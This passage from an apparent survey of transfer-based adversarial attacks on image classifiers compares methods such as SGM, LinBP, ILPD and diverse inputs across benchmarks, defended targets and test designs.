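| Attack | VGG16 | SENet-154 | Inception-v4 | ConViT-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 45.0 | 17.8 | 13.7 | 2.8 |
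| PGD + SGM | 58.7 | 37.9 | 27.0 | 7.9 |
| RFA | 87.7 | 75.2 | 66.5 | 36.8 |
| RFA + SGM | 93.5 | 83.5 | 75.1 | 51.4 |

Changing the source model helps much more here than changing the backward pass. The difference is greatest on ConViT-B, a transformer that PGD with SGM almost never fools. SGM still adds 14.6 points to RFA on that target, so SGM remains useful with a smoother source model.

However, *The Scissors Effect* (2026) found that DI's resizing hurts transfer from robustly trained sources. If smoothness simply added its own benefit, DI should still have helped. Robust training probably changes both which features the source model relies on and how sharply its loss curves, and RFA's results don't separate these two effects.

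### Which explanations overlap

Linearity, small interactions and flatness in input space are close to being the same explanation. To the second order, the change in loss is

$$\ell(x + \delta) - \ell(x) \approx \nabla_x \ell^T \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^T H \delta$$

The last term in the second-order Taylor expansion of the loss is half the total interaction, and it is also the curvature along the perturbation. If the loss is nearly linear, its Hessian is near zero, so this term is small. An experiment that reduces nonlinearity, interaction or curvature will therefore usually reduce the other two, and it can't show which one matters for transfer. The expansion is less accurate over the distances that real attacks cover, where ReLUs switch on and off.

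Gradient alignment is compatible with all the other accounts, because each can be read as a reason why two networks' gradients might agree. Shared features would make the networks' lower layers alike, balanced predictions would make their logit gradients alike, and lower curvature would keep their gradients similar as the attack changes the input. The data distribution could also provide a direction that works on many networks, but this account has the least evidence.

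The explanations also rest on different kinds of evidence. The link between the number of skip connections and transfer is a correlation, as is the link between sharpness and the learning-rate cut. Removing ReLUs, replacing masks, penalising interactions and training for flatness are interventions, and each improved transfer, but each also changed several properties at once.

A better experiment would separate explanations that depend on the target from those that depend only on the source. An attacker could use a trained ResNet as the source and make the target from a copy of it, freezing the copy's lower blocks and retraining its upper blocks from random initialization. The attacker would then apply SGM's decay either to the source's lower blocks, which the two models share, or to its upper blocks, which they don't.

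If SGM works by favouring features that both networks have, decay in the shared blocks should not help, because both networks already have every feature there. The whole gain should come from decay in the retrained blocks. If SGM instead works by reducing interactions or curvature, decay should help most in the blocks where it reduces them most, whether or not the target shares those blocks.

Repeating Li and colleagues' replacement experiment with SGM would similarly test the gradient alignment explanation. The experiment puts the target's masks and logit gradient into the source gradient. If SGM works by correcting mismatches in those two factors, it should then add little. If most of its gain remained, the cause would have to be the weights along the longer paths, which the replacements don't change.

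## When the gains hold and when they shrink

An average success rate can hide large differences between targets. The ResNet-50 comparison in which intermediate-level perturbation decay (ILPD) ranked first used 13 targets. Seven are conventional convolutional networks, such as VGG-19 and ResNet-152, and four are vision transformers. The other two are an MLP-Mixer and ConvNeXt-B, a newer convolutional network that borrows from transformer design. Li and colleagues ran every attack for 100 steps of size 1/255, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. The table shows average success rates in per cent.

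| Attack | All 13 targets | 7 convolutional | 4 transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 22.4 | 36.4 | 4.3 |
| SGM | 40.6 | 63.5 | 10.4 |
| LinBP | 41.2 | 67.8 | 7.6 |
| NAA | 46.4 | 74.4 | 10.3 |
| Diverse inputs (DI) | 46.9 | 72.6 | 13.2 |
| ILA++ | 47.0 | 71.6 | 14.3 |
| ILPD | 57.1 | 81.9 | 23.5 |

Every method helps on both convolutional networks and transformers, but the gain is mostly on the convolutional networks, which resemble the source. The Skip Gradient Method (SGM) adds 27 points on the convolutional targets and 6 on the transformers. SGM and linear backpropagation (LinBP) nearly tie overall, but LinBP is better on convolutional networks and SGM is better on transformers. ILPD leads in both groups, although its own authors ran the comparison.

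### SGM against diverse inputs

DI beats SGM by 6.3 points here. In the original SGM paper, SGM beat DI on every target, with either ResNet-152 or DenseNet-201 as the source model. Several differences between the studies could explain the reversal.

The number of steps and the budget can't fully explain DI's lead over SGM. A run of 100 steps should favour DI, because it draws a new random resizing at every step, while SGM has nothing random to average over. But the 2026 benchmark of Wang and colleagues used the same ten steps and 16/255 budget as Wu and colleagues, and DI still came out ahead, with 49.6% against 46.5% for SGM.

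The benchmark added momentum to both attacks, which may matter more. When Wu and colleagues did the same with DenseNet-201 as the source, neither attack outperformed the other on every target.

The gains also depend on the target models. In the benchmark, SGM and DI perform almost equally on three convolutional networks (64.9% and 64.8% on average), but DI leads on four transformers, 40.5% to 33.9%. Wu and colleagues tested only convolutional targets.

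The source model is less likely to explain the different results. Both later comparisons used ResNet-50, but Wu and colleagues also used it as a source against three targets, and SGM still outperformed DI. Their DI attack reached 54.0% on Inception-v3, close to the 53.8% that Xie and colleagues had published, so they did not run a weak version of it.

The remaining possible explanation is the decay factor γ. Li and colleagues ran the rival attacks with each attack's official code and settings, and the example command in SGM's code sets γ to 0.5 for a ResNet. At that value, SGM trails DI even in the original paper's results. If Li and colleagues copied the command, the choice of γ could explain much of the reversal. On convolutional targets, the two attacks seem close enough for such details to determine which performs better.

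### Gains over a stronger base attack

Most papers add their method to I-FGSM or momentum, which are easy to improve. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*, asked how much the methods add to a better starting point. Their benchmark, TA-Bench, covers more than 30 attacks and ten source models. The same group developed LinBP, ILA++ and ILPD, so it isn't neutral, but many of the results count against its own methods. (TA-Bench does not include ILPD.)

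The first step was a search for the best combination of standard remedies. The chosen combination adds random noise to the image, drops half of the perturbation's patches at random, resizes and shifts the image, and uses a variant of momentum. It processes only one altered copy of the image at each step, so it needs no more gradient computations than I-FGSM.

The next table compares adding a method to I-FGSM with adding it to this stronger base attack. The figures are the percentage of images misclassified, averaged over 15 target models that were not used for tuning, with a budget of 8/255.

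| Method added | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-B | ViT-B | Swin-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 → 47.6 | 10.5 → 57.5 | 6.8 → 57.9 | 4.1 → 51.3 |
| SGM | 23.1 → 50.1 | 19.8 → 66.5 | 9.2 → 60.2 | 6.6 → 68.1 |
| LinBP | 21.2 → 47.0 | 8.1 → 69.2 | 5.7 → 47.0 | 3.3 → 26.0 |
| ILA | 22.3 → 46.7 | 12.1 → 58.6 | 16.1 → 59.0 | 8.6 → 36.0 |
| ILA++ | 24.5 → 47.0 | 13.5 → 58.3 | 18.2 → 58.8 | 10.0 → 33.1 |
| NAA | 25.5 → 46.1 | 26.7 → 58.1 | 23.4 → 56.2 | 15.4 → 46.3 |

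With ResNet-50 as the source, all five methods at least double I-FGSM's success. Only SGM improves the stronger base attack, by 2.5 points, and the other four slightly reduce its success. Random changes to the image seem to provide most of the benefit that these methods add to I-FGSM. Averaged over all ten source models, the Intermediate Level Attack (ILA) leaves the targets with 52.65% accuracy, the same as the base attack alone.

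SGM holds up best, improving the stronger base attack from all eight source models to which it applies, by 2.3 to 16.8 points. It also helps with all eight under a budget of 16/255 and under a budget on the perturbation's Euclidean length. LinBP helps with only two of the ten sources, although one of them, ConvNeXt-B, gives the best result in the table.

TA-Bench is also relevant to the theory that weaker interactions between perturbed pixels improve transfer. The attack that penalises interactions computes many gradients per step on randomly altered copies of the image. When Li and colleagues gave a plain attack the same alterations and number of gradients, it transferred better than the attack with the penalty. Two other attacks that average gradients, VT and TAIG, also transferred less well than plain attacks modified in this way. The improvement attributed to the penalty may therefore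 come from the altered copies.

ILPD improves results when combined with at least one input transformation, DI. In ILPD's original study, DI alone fooled ConvNeXt-B 29.8% of the time, ILPD alone 44.5%, and the two together 53.4%. It is an open question whether ILPD would still help when added to the full combination from TA-Bench.

Newer attacks transfer even better. The following success rates, in per cent, come from Wang and colleagues' benchmark, with ResNet-50 as the source model and a perturbation budget of 16/255.

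| Attack | What it changes | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | Search | 57.9 | 37.4 | 14.5 |
| DI | Input image | 71.0 | 57.1 | 27.5 |
| SGM | Backward pass | 73.2 | 45.9 | 18.9 |
| LinBP | Backward pass | 87.7 | 47.5 | 18.9 |
| ILPD | Hidden layer | 87.4 | 72.2 | 44.6 |
| L2T | Input image | 95.1 | 90.7 | 63.2 |
| MEF | Search | 95.3 | 91.4 | 68.4 |
| OPS | Input image and perturbation | 98.8 | 98.7 | 90.6 |

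L2T learns which transformations to apply at each step, MEF searches for flat maxima of the loss, and OPS combines many random transformations with random perturbations. All three beat SGM, LinBP and ILPD on every target in the table, by a wide margin on ViT. However, the benchmark fixes the number of steps but not the number of gradients per step, and Wang and colleagues warn that many recent attacks gain by averaging over several copies of the image. SGM and LinBP need only one gradient per step, so the comparison does not give every method the same amount of computation.

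### Budget and number of steps

With I-FGSM as the base attack, a larger perturbation budget makes the gains look bigger. On nine TA-Bench targets, with ResNet-50 as the source, SGM raises the success rate from 12.2% to 27.4% at 8/255 and from 23.0% to 50.5% at 16/255. The Neuron Attribution-based Attack (NAA) raises it by 17 percentage points at the smaller budget and 47 at the larger one.

At 16/255, the stronger base attack already succeeds 84.7% of the time, which leaves less room for improvement. SGM adds 2.7 percentage points there, compared with 3.7 at 8/255. But it eliminates a larger share of the base attack's remaining failures, 18% compared with 10% at 8/255.

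The intermediate-level attacks also improve more on the base attack when the budget is larger. Averaged over ten source models, ILA++ improves on the stronger base attack by 0.9 points at 8/255 and 4.2 points at 16/255, where ILA improves on it by 5.0 points. The larger budget may let the attack enlarge the feature perturbation enough to make up for following a fixed guide.

At very large budgets the methods draw closer again, as LinBP and ILA did at 0.1 on the 0–1 scale.

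The number of steps seems to matter most for two-stage attacks. In the 100-step comparison at the start of this section, ILA++ beats SGM and LinBP by about six points, but it falls behind both in the ten-step benchmark of Wang and colleagues. Averaged over the seven undefended targets in that benchmark, ILA++ reaches 30.2%, compared with 34.3% for momentum, 47.2% for SGM and 48.5% for LinBP.

However, the two studies used different versions of ILA++. Li and colleagues used the later one, which adds random transformations, so the difference in method partly explains the change in rank.

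### Source and target architecture

ResNet-50 is the usual source model, but not always the best one. With I-FGSM, it had the highest average success rate of TA-Bench's ten source models when each was tested against the other nine. Its rate was 12.2%, compared with 9.7% for the vision transformer ViT-B. With the stronger base attack, ViT-B outperforms ResNet-50 by about ten points on the held-out targets, probably in part because eight of those 15 targets are also transformers.

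With SGM added to the stronger base attack, examples made on ViT-B fooled five convolutional networks between 63% and 72% of the time, and examples made on ResNet-50 fooled four transformers between 52% and 63% of the time. Transfer was therefore somewhat easier from the transformer to convolutional networks than in the other direction.

ResNet-50 is still a much better choice than ViT-B against older convolutional networks. It reached 97.3% on VGG-19 and 92.1% on Inception-v3, compared with 71.7% and 63.6% for ViT-B. An attacker who doesn't know the target's architecture gets more even results from ViT-B, whose lowest result was 62.8%, compared with 51.7% for ResNet-50.

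The source model's training also affects the gain. ViT-B and DeiT-B have the same architecture but were trained differently. On the held-out targets, SGM adds 2.3 points to the stronger base attack when the source is ViT-B and 7.9 when it is DeiT-B.

The benefit of specially trained source models also depends on the base attack. With plain I-FGSM, RFA's lightly adversarially trained ResNet-50 misled the nine targets 52.5% of the time, compared with 12.2% for an ordinary ResNet-50. With the stronger base attack, RFA's model reached 57.0% and the ordinary network reached 64.3%. DRA, which fine-tunes the source to push adversarial examples away from the data distribution, did slightly worse with the stronger attack. This agrees with the finding in *The Scissors Effect* that resizing hurts transfer from robustly trained sources.

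### The best layer moves

TA-Bench reports a layer sweep for the intermediate-level attacks on each source model, using 500 images separate from the test images. For ILA on ResNet-50, the best position was the second of the network's four stages with I-FGSM and the fourth with the stronger base attack. On ViT-B, the best position moved from the fourth of the 12 blocks to the last. ILA++ showed the same shift on both networks.

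A likely reason is that ILA becomes an ordinary attack when it targets a layer near the output, so if the base attack is already good, tuning selects the layer that changes it least. This would also explain why ILA and the stronger base attack have the same average.

The best layer depends on the base attack, so an attacker can't take it from a paper that used a different base attack. A layer chosen with I-FGSM may be far too early for an attack that includes input transformations.

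ILPD is less sensitive to the choice of layer. Li and colleagues found that it outperformed ILA++, NAA and LinBP at every position they tried on both ResNet-50 and a CIFAR-10 VGG-19. Its lead was largest in the lower layers, where the other methods are much weaker. That sweep used plain I-FGSM, so it didn't test whether ILPD's best position would also move towards the output with a stronger base attack.

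### Targeted attacks

Gains on untargeted attacks are a poor predictor of gains on targeted ones. Wang and colleagues ran targeted attacks for 300 steps instead of ten, again with ResNet-50 as the source. The figures are the percentage of images that received the chosen label.

| Attack | ResNet-50 (source) | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ILPD | 14.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| BFA | 24.8 | 4.2 | 3.5 | 1.0 |
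| Logit attack | 57.2 | 22.8 | 19.4 | 2.4 |
| Clean Feature Mixup | 99.1 | 54.2 | 46.9 | 21.6 |
| L2T | 100.0 | 80.5 | 79.4 | 41.5 |

ILPD and BFA are among the best hidden-layer methods for untargeted attacks, but in targeted attacks they mostly fail even on the source model, so overfitting to that model does not explain their low transfer. ILPD's mixing weight may be the cause of its failure. When the weight is small, a fraction of the feature perturbation has to produce the chosen label, which is much harder than causing any misclassification. The full perturbation may then push the input past the target class into another one.

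Clean Feature Mixup also weakens the adversarial signal inside the network, yet it almost always succeeds on the source model and transfers far better. It chooses layers and mixing proportions at random, so the signal is much stronger at some steps than at others. Attacking hidden features can work for targeted attacks, but adapting a method designed for untargeted attacks takes more than changing the label in the loss.

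The logit attack raises the chosen class's score without using any hidden layer, yet it beats ILPD and BFA on every network in the table.

### Ensembles of source models

In the same benchmark, an untargeted momentum attack fooled ViT 32.2% of the time when it used four convolutional networks at once, and 14.5% of the time when it used only ResNet-50. ILPD, also using only ResNet-50, fooled ViT 44.6% of the time. A better attack on one model can beat a simple attack on four, at least when the target has a different architecture.

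SGM's gains in percentage points shrink when the attacker uses an ensemble. In experiments by Wu and colleagues, adding SGM to DI raised the success rate on Inception-v3 by 17.7 points when the examples were crafted on DenseNet-201 alone, but by only 5.6 points when they were crafted on three source models. In both cases, SGM eliminated 44% of the failures left by DI. On Inception-v4, that share fell slightly, from 36% with the single source to 30% with the ensemble. So SGM helps almost as much with an ensemble, and the gain in points is smaller mostly because DI already succeeds more often there.

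### Defended targets

The attacks' success varies widely between kinds of defended network. Wu and colleagues ran attacks with 20 steps and a budget of 16/255 against networks that had undergone ensemble adversarial training. The table below shows success rates, in per cent, against an Inception-v3 trained on adversarial examples from three models. The ensemble in the table consists of ResNet-34, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-201.

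| Attack | From ResNet-152 | From DenseNet-201 | From the ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 12.5 | 18.2 | 37.6 |
| DI | 28.5 | 34.8 | 65.3 |
| SGM | 31.6 | 41.5 | 66.1 |
| Translation invariance (TI) | 45.4 | 42.8 | 75.0 |
| TI + SGM | 52.6 | 46.1 | 87.7 |

TI beats SGM from every source, though only slightly from DenseNet-201. Adding SGM to TI helps in all three cases. DenseNet-201 was the best single source against ordinary networks, but here TI with SGM works best from ResNet-152.

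Stronger forms of adversarial training leave much less to gain. Li and colleagues tested ILPD on four robust networks with a budget of 8/255.

| Robust target | I-FGSM | DI | NAA | ILPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 11.7 | 15.8 | 22.9 | 25.3 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 10.9 | 34.0 | 37.0 | 50.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 9.1 | 9.7 | 10.8 | 11.4 |
| DeiT-S | 10.6 | 11.0 | 11.4 | 11.9 |

ILPD improves on I-FGSM by 14 points on average, but EfficientNet-B0 accounts for more than two thirds of that gain. On the robust ResNet-50, the gain is only 2.3 points, even though the source model has the same architecture. Sharing an architecture evidently doesn't ensure a large gain when the two networks have been trained so differently.

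TA-Bench's newer robust targets are adversarially trained versions of ConvNeXt-B, Swin-B and a vision transformer. With ResNet-50 as the source, their average accuracy was 95.6% under I-FGSM, 94.2% under the stronger base attack, and 93.8% when SGM was added to that stronger attack. Across all ten source models and all the methods that change the backward pass or the objective, the lowest accuracy was 92.1%, from SGM on DeiT-B. RFA, which uses an adversarially trained source, lowered accuracy to 86.4%. Against these networks, using a source with similar training helps more than editing the gradient of an ordinary one.

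SGM and LinBP gain little against DiffPure, a defence that cleans the image first by trying to remove the perturbation with a diffusion model. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, SGM succeeded against it 15.0% of the time and LinBP 17.1%, compared with 13.3% for momentum and 15.8% for one-step FGSM. OPS reached 88.9%, so the weak results for SGM and LinBP reflect the limits of those attacks more than the strength of DiffPure.

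### How the test design changes the gains

Some reported success is not success at all, because the target would have misclassified the image anyway. Suppose a target gets a share e of the clean images wrong and still gets them wrong after the attack. If the attack fools a share s of the others, the reported success rate is

$$R = e + (1 - e)\,s$$

With e = 0.39, an attack that fools 2% of the correctly classified images scores 40.2%, and one that fools 10% scores 45.1%. Both attacks are weak, but their scores make them look stronger. The second also looks only slightly better than the first, although it fools five times as many of these images.

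This probably happens in Wang and colleagues' benchmark, whose success rate counts every misclassified image. On the adversarially trained target, I-FGSM scores 39.7%, ILA 40.0%, momentum 40.6%, and SGM and LinBP both 41.3%. Since such different attacks score so similarly, most of the errors were probably there before the attack. The benchmark's averages also include the source model, where nearly every attack scores close to 100%. Both choices push the averages closer together, so the near-tie between SGM (46.5%) and LinBP (46.6%) is weak evidence of how the two attacks compare on any one target.

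Wu and colleagues' results on defended targets may also include some of these false successes. TA-Bench avoids them by using only images that every target classified correctly, but this may understate attack success, since such images are probably easier to classify than average and harder to turn into errors.

Attacks look stronger when they are tested on older models. The ordinary targets in the 2026 benchmark all date from 2021 or earlier. TA-Bench has a held-out set of 15 models, some of them newer and larger, such as ConvNeXt V2-L and the transformer EVA-02-L. With ResNet-50 as the source model, the stronger base attack misled TA-Bench's nine original targets 64.3% of the time but the held-out models only 47.6%. The held-out set also contains older networks, such as MobileNet-v2 and DenseNet-161, so the success rate on the newest models alone may well be lower.

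Tuning on the target, which a real transfer attacker can't do, can also inflate a gain. TA-Bench tuned each method on the ten original models and then tested it on the 15 held-out ones, which gives a rough idea of the effect. Averaged over all source models, NAA's gain over I-FGSM fell from 18.9 to 14.1 points, and ILA++'s fell from 11.7 to 8.7. Some of the decline must come from the held-out models being harder to fool, since I-FGSM also did worse on them. On the stronger base attack, ILA++ went from a gain of 0.9 points to a loss of 0.3. The effect is too small to matter for a gain of 20 points, but it can change the ranking of methods with similar scores.

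Networks with the same name may have different weights. Wang and colleagues note that recent ResNet weights in torchvision, a widely used software library, were trained with stronger data augmentation and are more robust, and they recommend using them. A study that uses the older weights may report higher success for the same attack.

Deployed systems also process an image before classifying it. The usual pipeline for a ResNet-50, for example, resizes the image and crops it to the centre. When Li and colleagues restored each target's usual processing, I-FGSM's average success fell from 13.8% to 12.2%. Many studies skip this step, and some test perturbed images without saving them as ordinary image files, which would round the pixel values.

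Tests on commercial systems would avoid some of these problems. Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images*, ran 23 attacks against 11 defences and included Google Cloud Vision, a commercial image-recognition service. Attackers can't inspect such a service's architecture, training data or image processing, so it is a more realistic test of transfer attacks than another public ImageNet model.
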